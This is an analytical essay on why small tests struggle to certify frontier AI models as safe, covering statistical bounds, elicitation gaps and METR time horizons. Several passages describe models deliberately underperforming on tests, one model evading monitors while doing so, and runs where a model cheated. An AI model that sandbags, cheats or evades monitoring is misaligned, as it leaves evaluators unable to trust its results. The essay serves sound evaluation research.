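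All eight prompt sets are weak at comparing models. Developers often report that a new model is safer than the last one, so Kaur calculated how often each set would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The smallest set would detect it 15% of the time and the largest 59%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them, so the audit shows what sets of this size could detect, not how any particular model behaves.

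A clean result can also be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. On 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only about 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate, and one harmful answer would be stronger evidence for the higher rate.

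Kaur argues that no test set of feasible size can certify a model against very rare harms. Kaur's standard is that a clean result should at least halve the odds that the harm rate is p rather than p/2, which takes about 1.39/p prompts. A test set limited to 100,000 prompts cannot meet this standard if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that weapons-related harms are that rare, because nobody has measured their rates well. If they are, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence.

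The ceiling of 100,000 is a round number, and a developer with enough computing power could exceed it if both the prompts and the grading are automated. Ten million prompts would lower the limit to about 1.4 in 10 million. The limit is much higher for tests that need people. A developer that can afford 500 sessions with biologists can't meet Kaur's standard for any rate below about 0.28%, and halving the odds is already a modest standard. Kaur derives a stricter one from how bad each of the two possible errors would be.

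Besides adding prompts, testers can get past this limit by counting partial successes, such as a model completing most of a dangerous procedure. These happen more often, so measuring them takes fewer trials, but testers then have to argue that a model that rarely gets partway will almost never finish. They can also use elicitation methods that separate dangerous models from harmless ones more sharply, which Kaur finds far more efficient than enlarging a weak test.

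All these bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two of the sets with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the users' questions. That might not matter if the test prompts resemble what attackers type, but nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

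### When prompts are related

Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few. If a model fails at one version, it will probably fail at the others too, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. A standard correction from survey research, the design effect, estimates how much less:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0, the prompts are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, every version in a family gives the same result, so a family of ten counts as one prompt. The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect.

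Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample is about 274 prompts. The upper bound for a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.09%, so the test no longer shows that the model is below the 1% threshold. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample would be only 153 prompts.

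Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into the formula for a clean result is only an approximation, and recommends a model in which each family has its own success rate. In the example with families of ten, one such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 0.82%, which would meet the threshold after all. Both calculations use the same correlation, so whether the AI passes depends on a statistical choice that few readers of a safety report would notice, and a certifier should therefore specify the method in advance.

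Testers can't estimate the correlation between outcomes within a family from a clean result, because every prompt has the same outcome. They have to estimate it from other models that sometimes succeed, or assume a cautious value.

Running each prompt several times creates the same problem. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that would draw such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. In one of the four cases, about half were. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the rate per response, which is what a user would experience. Kaur looked at nine public reports on frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of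 both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Rare failures in software and driving

Safety engineers met these limits long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what one may conclude when a program has run for some time without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure, after t<sub>0</sub> such hours, is

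t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

If t equals t<sub>0</sub>, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the odds are therefore even that the next thousand will also be free of failures. Similarly, an observer who knows nothing about an AI model except that it failed 299 attempts in a row should expect about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 299. This matters when a model that has been tested a few hundred times is about to be released to millions of users.

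Littlewood and Strigini considered targets such as the aircraft standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing, an observer must first watch it run that long without a failure. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and want even odds that the program will survive a million, they must essentially believe it has those odds before they start, because the test adds almost no evidence.

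Littlewood and Strigini were skeptical of the usual sources of prior confidence, one of which is a good record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. The same formula applies when a developer argues that its new model is safe because the last ten were. If anything, it overstates the chance of success, because it assumes that every product is equally likely to succeed, whereas each new AI model tends to be more capable than the last.

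Fixing a fault also makes some of the earlier evidence obsolete. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. An AI developer that retrains a model after a bad test result has much the same problem. It can't simply add the new clean trials to the old ones, because the old ones came from a different model.

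*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013, when the rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure assumes the cars have a perfect record. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they were safer at all. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. Certifying an AI model that is just below its danger threshold is difficult for the same reason, though on a much smaller scale.

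Kalra and Paddock found that ruling out an injury rate higher than that of human drivers would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. They still concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, and suggested simulations, pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence comes in.

Ten years later, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the driverless-car company Waymo had covered 271 million miles, with an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate is Waymo's own. The company collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, not in tests before release. It could expand gradually because a crash harms only a few people and it can pull its cars off the road. An AI developer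 can do the same with a model whose failures are small and visible, but not with one whose failure could lead to a pandemic.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything known about a car apart from its mileage. It points out that nobody would build a self-driving car without taking many precautions, which justify some confidence before testing, and asks how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is a fairer question, and it applies to AI too, since a small model that can't do basic chemistry hardly needs 30,000 trials on making nerve agents. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior confidence, which the developer has to justify as carefully as the test.

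### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Researchers have tried to learn more from each trial than whether the model succeeded. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. A prompt that the model refuses in one test might still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. A developer that measures the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt can see how close the model came to failing, even if it never failed during testing.

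Most of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to produce a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that if q is the probability of a harmful answer from the worst prompt in a set of n, −ln q falls by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000. Then −ln q has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If the trend continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

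The method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test set, after a transformation that should make the trend straight. It comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the worst flood in a century.

They tried this on four Anthropic models, using prompts that asked for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance so they could compare their forecasts with what happened. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, including much smaller ones, they did so 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the worst, did worse and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

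These are good results for forecasts that extend a hundred times beyond their data, but a certifier would need to meet a stricter standard. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while a 95% upper confidence bound should be too low no more than 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list measures of uncertainty among the improvements still to be made. In the meantime, a certifier could multiply each forecast by a safety margin, perhaps ten or a hundred, but the trend might not hold beyond the range the researchers checked. The largest deployment they simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model receives billions of requests.

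The experiments mostly measured how likely a model was to produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment, closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Both kinds of experiment concern a model that can give the answer but usually refuses. It is less clear whether the method would work for an ability the model may lack, such as planning a long series of laboratory steps, where the measured probability might be zero for every prompt in the test.

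Another approach is to make the rare event more common and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. The researchers sample from the altered model and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time. However, the estimate will be too low if the original model gives kinds of harmful answers that the altered one rarely produces.

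Developers have also begun simulating real use before release by testing models on prompts that resemble their users' prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's version also loses precision once a behavior becomes rare enough. The test prompts are more realistic, but the method still relies on counting how often the behavior occurs.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose past requests are a fair guide to their future ones. But attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, as the researchers acknowledge, and a forecast based on one team's prompts is weak evidence of what a more skillful team would find.

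## Whether limited elicitation can show what a model cannot do

Suppose a model fails all 299 attempts at a dangerous task, which puts its success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A year later, someone gives the same model better tools, and it succeeds one time in five. The bound was correct, but only for the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers used. If they had run 3,000 attempts with the same weak tools and all had failed, the bound would have dropped to 0.1% and misled people more about what the model could do with better tools.

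Running more trials reduces the uncertainty from chance but not the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what the testers drew out of the model and what others could draw out later. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test configuration unless the testers report how they elicited those abilities. In their review of academic papers that evaluate language models, only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

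Small shortcomings in a test can also compound. They calculate that if each of nine aspects of the setup preserves 90% of a model's ability, the test shows only 39% of it. They caution that this is an illustration, not an estimate, because the aspects interact.

### Lower bounds and realistic attackers

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. When a model fails a test, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen its best performance. It might still succeed with further training or new tools. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might manage them all if given the right documents.

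In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. They also hold that failing to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. But the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the testers would be to find the ability in a model that had it. If the testers would nearly always find it, their failure is strong evidence.

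Barnett and Thiergart accept an exception for misuse. A certifier assessing misuse needs to know only what malicious people could get the model to do, which may be less than it is capable of. Testers who are better at drawing out the model's abilities than any likely attacker can therefore support a claim of low risk. They may have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further. They lose these advantages if attackers obtain the model's weights, and they may never match a hostile state. The exception also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human has drawn out.

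Developers rely heavily on this exception. The realistic-attacker test in Anthropic's 2024 policy is one example, and OpenAI took a similar approach to gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) considers attackers who train the model to stop refusing requests, and more sophisticated attackers who also train it to be more capable in a dangerous field. OpenAI did this training itself to estimate how dangerous the resulting model could be.

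OpenAI and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that their tests may not reveal everything a model can do. OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities", but its framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the whole point of these tests is to establish an upper bound. Google DeepMind concedes that "there will always be some way of improving the model's capability at the task", so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. It considers having testers work harder than an attacker probably would, but thinks this is likely too conservative and leaves open how much effort is enough.

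Testers who only match one attacker's effort may do too little, because a popular model can have many attackers. Suppose a competent team has a 5% chance of finding a trick that unlocks a dangerous ability. One team of testers will probably miss it, but if 100 equally competent teams of attackers look for it independently, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99%.

### Tools and computing power

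Researchers can measure the size of the gap, at least for methods that already exist. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) left models unchanged and gave them more inference compute. Their main experiment used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five runs at every task with feedback after each answer on whether it was right, and five runs without that feedback.

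The researchers let the model use far more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than the usual limits allow. They also let it replace earlier parts of its work with a summary when it ran short of space, and submit up to 999 answers. They deliberately kept these methods simple, so a determined user might achieve larger gains.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
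|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gap evidently depends on the task. Testers already used generous limits on software engineering tasks, so there was little left to gain. On HealthBench, raising the limit more than 600-fold had almost no effect. A certifier therefore can't apply the gap measured on one kind of task to another.

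Feedback also increased the gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained an average of 15.5 points when they learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, so a cyber test without feedback may understate the danger. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen has to wait much longer to learn whether they worked. Some of the gain without feedback reflects generous scoring, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, while a real user would have to know which answer to trust.

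McFadyen and colleagues also used results from two cyber evaluations. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the testers had not seen their best performance even with this simple method. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a fixed budget may therefore miss more of what models can do with each generation, and a developer that reuses last year's budget may underestimate progress.

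Extra computing power doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget brought one model only negligible gains on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The model seemed to spend its tokens unproductively. This result shows only that more tokens didn't help, and the model might still do better with different tools, which produced Naptime's gains.

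### Abilities that a model hides

A model may also score low because it is deliberately underperforming. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a model might have learned to do badly on certain tests. To find out whether testers could detect this, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other team had to work out which models were hiding abilities.

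In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could study the models' answers, vary the prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two hiding models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few worked examples, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

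The training worked much better than these verdicts suggest. A single correct demonstration of the test task was enough to bring out the full ability of every model that was hiding it. The testers struggled because training sometimes improved the honest models too, so they couldn't tell a recovered skill from a new one. That distinction matters little to a certifier if attackers could do the same training, because a model that crosses the danger threshold after a little training is a risk either way.

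Other researchers have recovered hidden abilities without further training. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested eleven password-locked models and adjusted one feature of their internal activity. This closed 94% to 101% of the gap between the models' scores when hiding their abilities and their honest scores, about as much as training did. Finding the adjustment took only two to five pairs of examples, and one found with school science questions also recovered hazardous knowledge. But the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the model to underperform, which testers may not know.

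*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly identifies small components of a model that researchers can alter to reveal hidden abilities, with little effect on its honest performance. The researchers set aside 400 general-knowledge questions for training and tuning. Questions with known answers are much harder to find for a dangerous task that nobody has carried out than for general knowledge.

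These results should reassure a certifier somewhat, but the test models may be too easy. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms strategically. Their experiments also used tasks with clear right answers, and training on one task didn't recover abilities the model was hiding on another. The demonstrations came from a stronger model, which testers of the most advanced model don't have. Barnett and Thiergart similarly point out that nobody can write correct training examples for abilities beyond those of any human.

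The problem now extends beyond small research models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to evade the company's monitors, could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI otherwise found Astra better behaved than its predecessor, but concedes that in its tests of the model's behavior, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored, but it gives no method for calculating that bound.

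### Counting campaigns

If testers' failure is only as informative as their skill, someone has to measure that skill. Kaur proposes a method that starts by counting elicitation campaigns instead of prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start from the beginning without using what the first person learned.

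If a hundred prompts fail independently, the upper bound on their success rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. If the hundred prompts were all part of one campaign, the upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Five failed campaigns would still leave that bound at 45%.

Campaigns can still be valuable because a good one is very likely to find an ability that exists. To learn how likely, testers run campaigns on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Call the share of these campaigns that find it q<sub>1</sub>. They also need q<sub>0</sub>, the share of campaigns that would report the ability in a model that is actually safe. This can happen if, for example, graders accept plausible plans that wouldn't work. Each independent clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

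(1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)

If q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Someone who began with even odds that the model was dangerous would put the chance at 10% after one clean campaign. Kaur calculates that learning as much from an ordinary test set would take roughly 4,400 prompts, if the dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and the acceptable one half as often.

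If q<sub>0</sub> is instead 0.85, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and the chance falls only from 50% to 40%. The campaign still finds the ability just as often in dangerous models, but it also reports the ability in 85% of safe ones, so its result hardly depends on whether the model is dangerous. Five clean campaigns of this kind change the odds by a factor of about 7.6, less than one clean campaign does with the lower q<sub>0</sub>.

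| Finds the ability in a dangerous model | Reports it in a safe model | Chance of danger after one clean campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 12% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 12% |

The table assumes even odds at the start and fully independent campaigns. The testers in its last row rarely raise false alarms but usually miss the ability, and their clean results are no stronger evidence that a model lacks it than those of testers who raise false alarms most of the time. A laboratory that publishes only its success rate on dangerous models therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which a certifier also needs. Kaur finds that laboratories often build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeed on them.

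The auditing game gives a rough idea of what such measurements might look like. In the first phase, the testers flagged one of the two hiding models and all three honest ones. Five models are far too few to estimate either rate, but if these rates were typical, an unflagged model would be more likely to be hiding something than a flagged one.

Reliable estimates need many more controls. Suppose testers find the ability in 9 of 10 dangerous controls and wrongly report it in 1 of 10 safe ones. At 95% confidence for each rate, the true figures could be as bad as 61% and 39%. In that case, a campaign that found nothing would lower the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of only about 1.5, instead of 9. With 100 controls of each kind and the same proportions, the factor would be at least about 5. Since a campaign may take a skilled team weeks, few developers could run that many.

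### When controls and campaigns mislead

The method also fails if the control is easier to elicit than the model under test. A developer might create a control by training a model on the dangerous skill, which would probably make the skill easy to elicit. Testers might then find it 90% of the time in the control but only 40% of the time in a new model that had acquired it some other way. They would believe a campaign that found nothing had cut the odds of danger to a ninth of their earlier value, when it had cut them only to two thirds. The error could be even greater if a model recognizes tests and holds back. Kaur acknowledges that using any control means assuming it resembles the target.

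The estimate of false reports has a similar weakness, because it requires models that testers know to be safe. An older, much weaker model is convenient, but it may be less able to produce the convincing nonsense that fools graders. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit for q<sub>0</sub> when testers can't estimate it well, which makes a clean result weaker evidence.

Campaigns by similar teams are not independent either, because testers who read the same papers and use the same tools tend to miss the same things. Suppose each team misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time, and half of those misses come from a blind spot that all the teams share. Five clean campaigns would reduce the odds of danger by a factor of about 59,000 if the teams were independent, but by a factor of only about 12 with the shared blind spot, which is hardly better than one campaign. A certifier would learn more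 from a second team with different training and tools than from four more teams like the first.

### Turning a gap into a safety margin

If the gap is known, a safety margin can cover it. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 5%, and experience suggests that later users will at most triple the rate that testers achieve. The testers must then show that their rate is below about 1.7%, which takes 179 attempts without a success instead of 59. For a twentyfold gap like Naptime's, they would need 1,197. This assumes that the model has some chance of succeeding under test conditions. If it cannot succeed without a certain tool, no number of attempts without that tool will reveal the danger.

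To measure the gap, a developer could retest its older models with the latest methods and see how far their scores rise. Suppose it did this for ten models and set the margin at the largest rise. Even if the next model were no different in kind, there would be a 1 in 11 chance that its score would rise by more than that margin. The developer would need 19 past models to reduce that chance to 5%.

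The average gap would make a poor margin. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0, so some models must have gained far more than the average. They also found that newer models make better use of large budgets, which is a reason to expect future gaps to exceed past ones.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show formally how a margin depends on the quality of the tests. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the most severe one that the tests detect as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. They assume that tests never detect a danger that isn't there, so the estimate can only be too low. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r, the chance that they fail to place a model above a threshold when it is really d levels above it is

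e<sup>−rd</sup>

With a sensitivity of 1, the tests miss a model one level above the threshold 37% of the time. To catch 95% of models exactly at the threshold, a certifier would have to act on any sign of danger within three levels below it. Tripling the sensitivity would reduce that margin to one level. Better testing therefore allows a smaller margin and fewer false failures. Bova and colleagues concede that these quantities will usually be hard to estimate accurately. A single scale of danger is also a considerable simplification.

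Without a measured gap, the certifier has to choose the margin by judgment, as Anthropic did with its sixfold buffer, which it later abandoned. Even when the gap has been measured, someone still has to decide how often later users may exceed the margin. A company that hasn't decided how much risk it would tolerate can call almost any margin sufficient. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies and found that all of them scored below 25% on defining that tolerance.

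### What outside testers can find in a week

Outside testers could supply the independent campaigns that Kaur's method needs, but developers often give them little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can try basic prompts and existing test sets, but they usually can't design new tests, build tools suited to the model or rerun failed tests, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

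What testers can conclude also depends on their access to the model. They often have "black-box" access, so they can send prompts and read the answers but can't examine or train the model. If the usual safeguards are on, testers may mistake a refusal for an inability. Developers can fix this by providing a version without refusal training. Limits on the number of prompts can also leave testers with too few trials for a useful statistical bound.

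Black-box testers also can't train the model on examples of the task, the method that worked best in the auditing game. Charnock and colleagues classify such training as "grey-box" access, along with seeing the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Full "white-box" access lets testers inspect and alter the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues think deeper access would make testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but testers would usually need more time to use it.

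Developers have reasons to limit testers' access and time. A tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising outsiders takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems by keeping the weights on their own servers and having testers work through a restricted interface or on site. A longer test may also delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during testing, the results may not apply to the released version.

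A short test that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than a long one. Suppose a month-long campaign would find a dangerous ability 90% of the time and a one-week campaign 50% of the time, and each would falsely report the ability in 10% of models that lack it. Finding nothing in a month would reduce the odds of danger ninefold, while finding nothing in a week would reduce them by a factor of 1.8. Four teams with a week each could do slightly better than one team with a month, but only if their misses were independent. They would not be independent if finding the ability required a tool that takes three weeks to build, because all four teams would then miss it.

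## What evaluators do when tests no longer rule danger out

Longer campaigns and better elicitation help when evaluators can name the task a dangerous model would perform, but some danger thresholds cover a whole job. One threshold in the policy Anthropic used until February 2026 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. No test covers all of that work, so Anthropic chose tasks such a researcher could do and treated failure at them as evidence that a model was below the threshold.

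A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test is saturated, and evaluators can't tell from it whether the model can do the whole job or is good only at tasks short and tidy enough to fit in a test.

### Task length as a measure of ability

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at METR, proposed a measure that can keep rising as models improve. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six runs at each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

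chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is an average over tasks that varied widely in difficulty for it. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model can also sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the resulting curve predicts that the model would complete roughly 16% of 20-hour tasks. If a single success could be catastrophic, a 50% horizon badly understates the danger. It is a better measure for research automation, because a researcher who fails half the time still needs a lot of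 supervision.

METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve each time. Many short tasks constrain the lower end, but the upper end depends on a few long ones. If a sample leaves out the long tasks that the model failed, little in the data shows at what task length the model stops succeeding, and the fitted horizon can become very long.

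### A six-month forecast

In November 2025 METR used this measurement to assess the danger that OpenAI's models might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. Either could happen before a release, so METR tried to set an upper limit on the capabilities of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the models OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

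METR generated many plausible combinations of the model's current horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier and projected each combination forward to April 2026. The 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, a level it considered too low for either danger.

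The case for 20 hours rests partly on oversight. A tenfold speedup leaves people a tenth of the time they had before, and METR thought that checking an AI's code in detail would often take longer than that. The AI would therefore have to work almost unsupervised, which is implausible if it fails half of all 20-hour tasks. METR had also seen agents solve hour-long coding problems and then make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The argument is sensible, but no experiment connects a particular horizon to a tenfold speedup, so the comparison still depends on METR's judgment.

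The estimate was also sensitive to small choices. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had reasonably scored 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes and also removing the faulty tasks gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper end of 17.4 hours. If that upper end had grown by the same factor as in the main projection, it would have reached about 40 hours, twice the limit METR was using.

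METR also needed assurances from OpenAI on matters that its tests could not settle:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute.
- OpenAI had shared any tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and knew of nothing that contradicted the main results.
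- It did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also supplied confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. METR did not verify this information, but it looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found none, though it cautioned that this was weak evidence.

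The forecast explicitly excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power. That limits its value after a halt, when a certifier would need such a forecast but the next model might be far more capable than the last. Even without a halt, the margin didn't last long. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16. These results show how soon a rival could pass a supposed worst case, though they don't refute METR's forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models.

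### Running out of long tasks

METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It did not think the top of that interval reflected the model's real ability, because the test had too few long tasks to bound that ability. METR said it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours, based on its experience with the model and the model's results on particular tasks and other benchmarks.

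METR was probably right, but it had set aside the upper bound, which a cautious certifier would use. If a developer had to prove a horizon below 20 hours, Opus 4.5 would fail by 25 minutes on the upper bound but pass comfortably on METR's judgment. A shortage of long tasks is a good reason to distrust a high upper bound, but it doesn't establish a smaller figure to use instead.

Which of two models a certifier ranks as more capable could also depend on the success rate used to measure their time horizons. Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter, at 27 minutes.

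METR (2026) enlarged its test in January but acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks. METR's February progress report (2026) called the larger version nearly saturated, and in May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Replacing the tasks is slow, since timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, even if everyone succeeded.

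Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans adds to the problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions hardly changed the rate of growth, but that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters more to certifiers, who have to compare the horizon with a threshold, than to forecasters, who care mostly about the rate of growth. At the current doubling time of about 3.6 months, an error of that size equals more than four months of progress.

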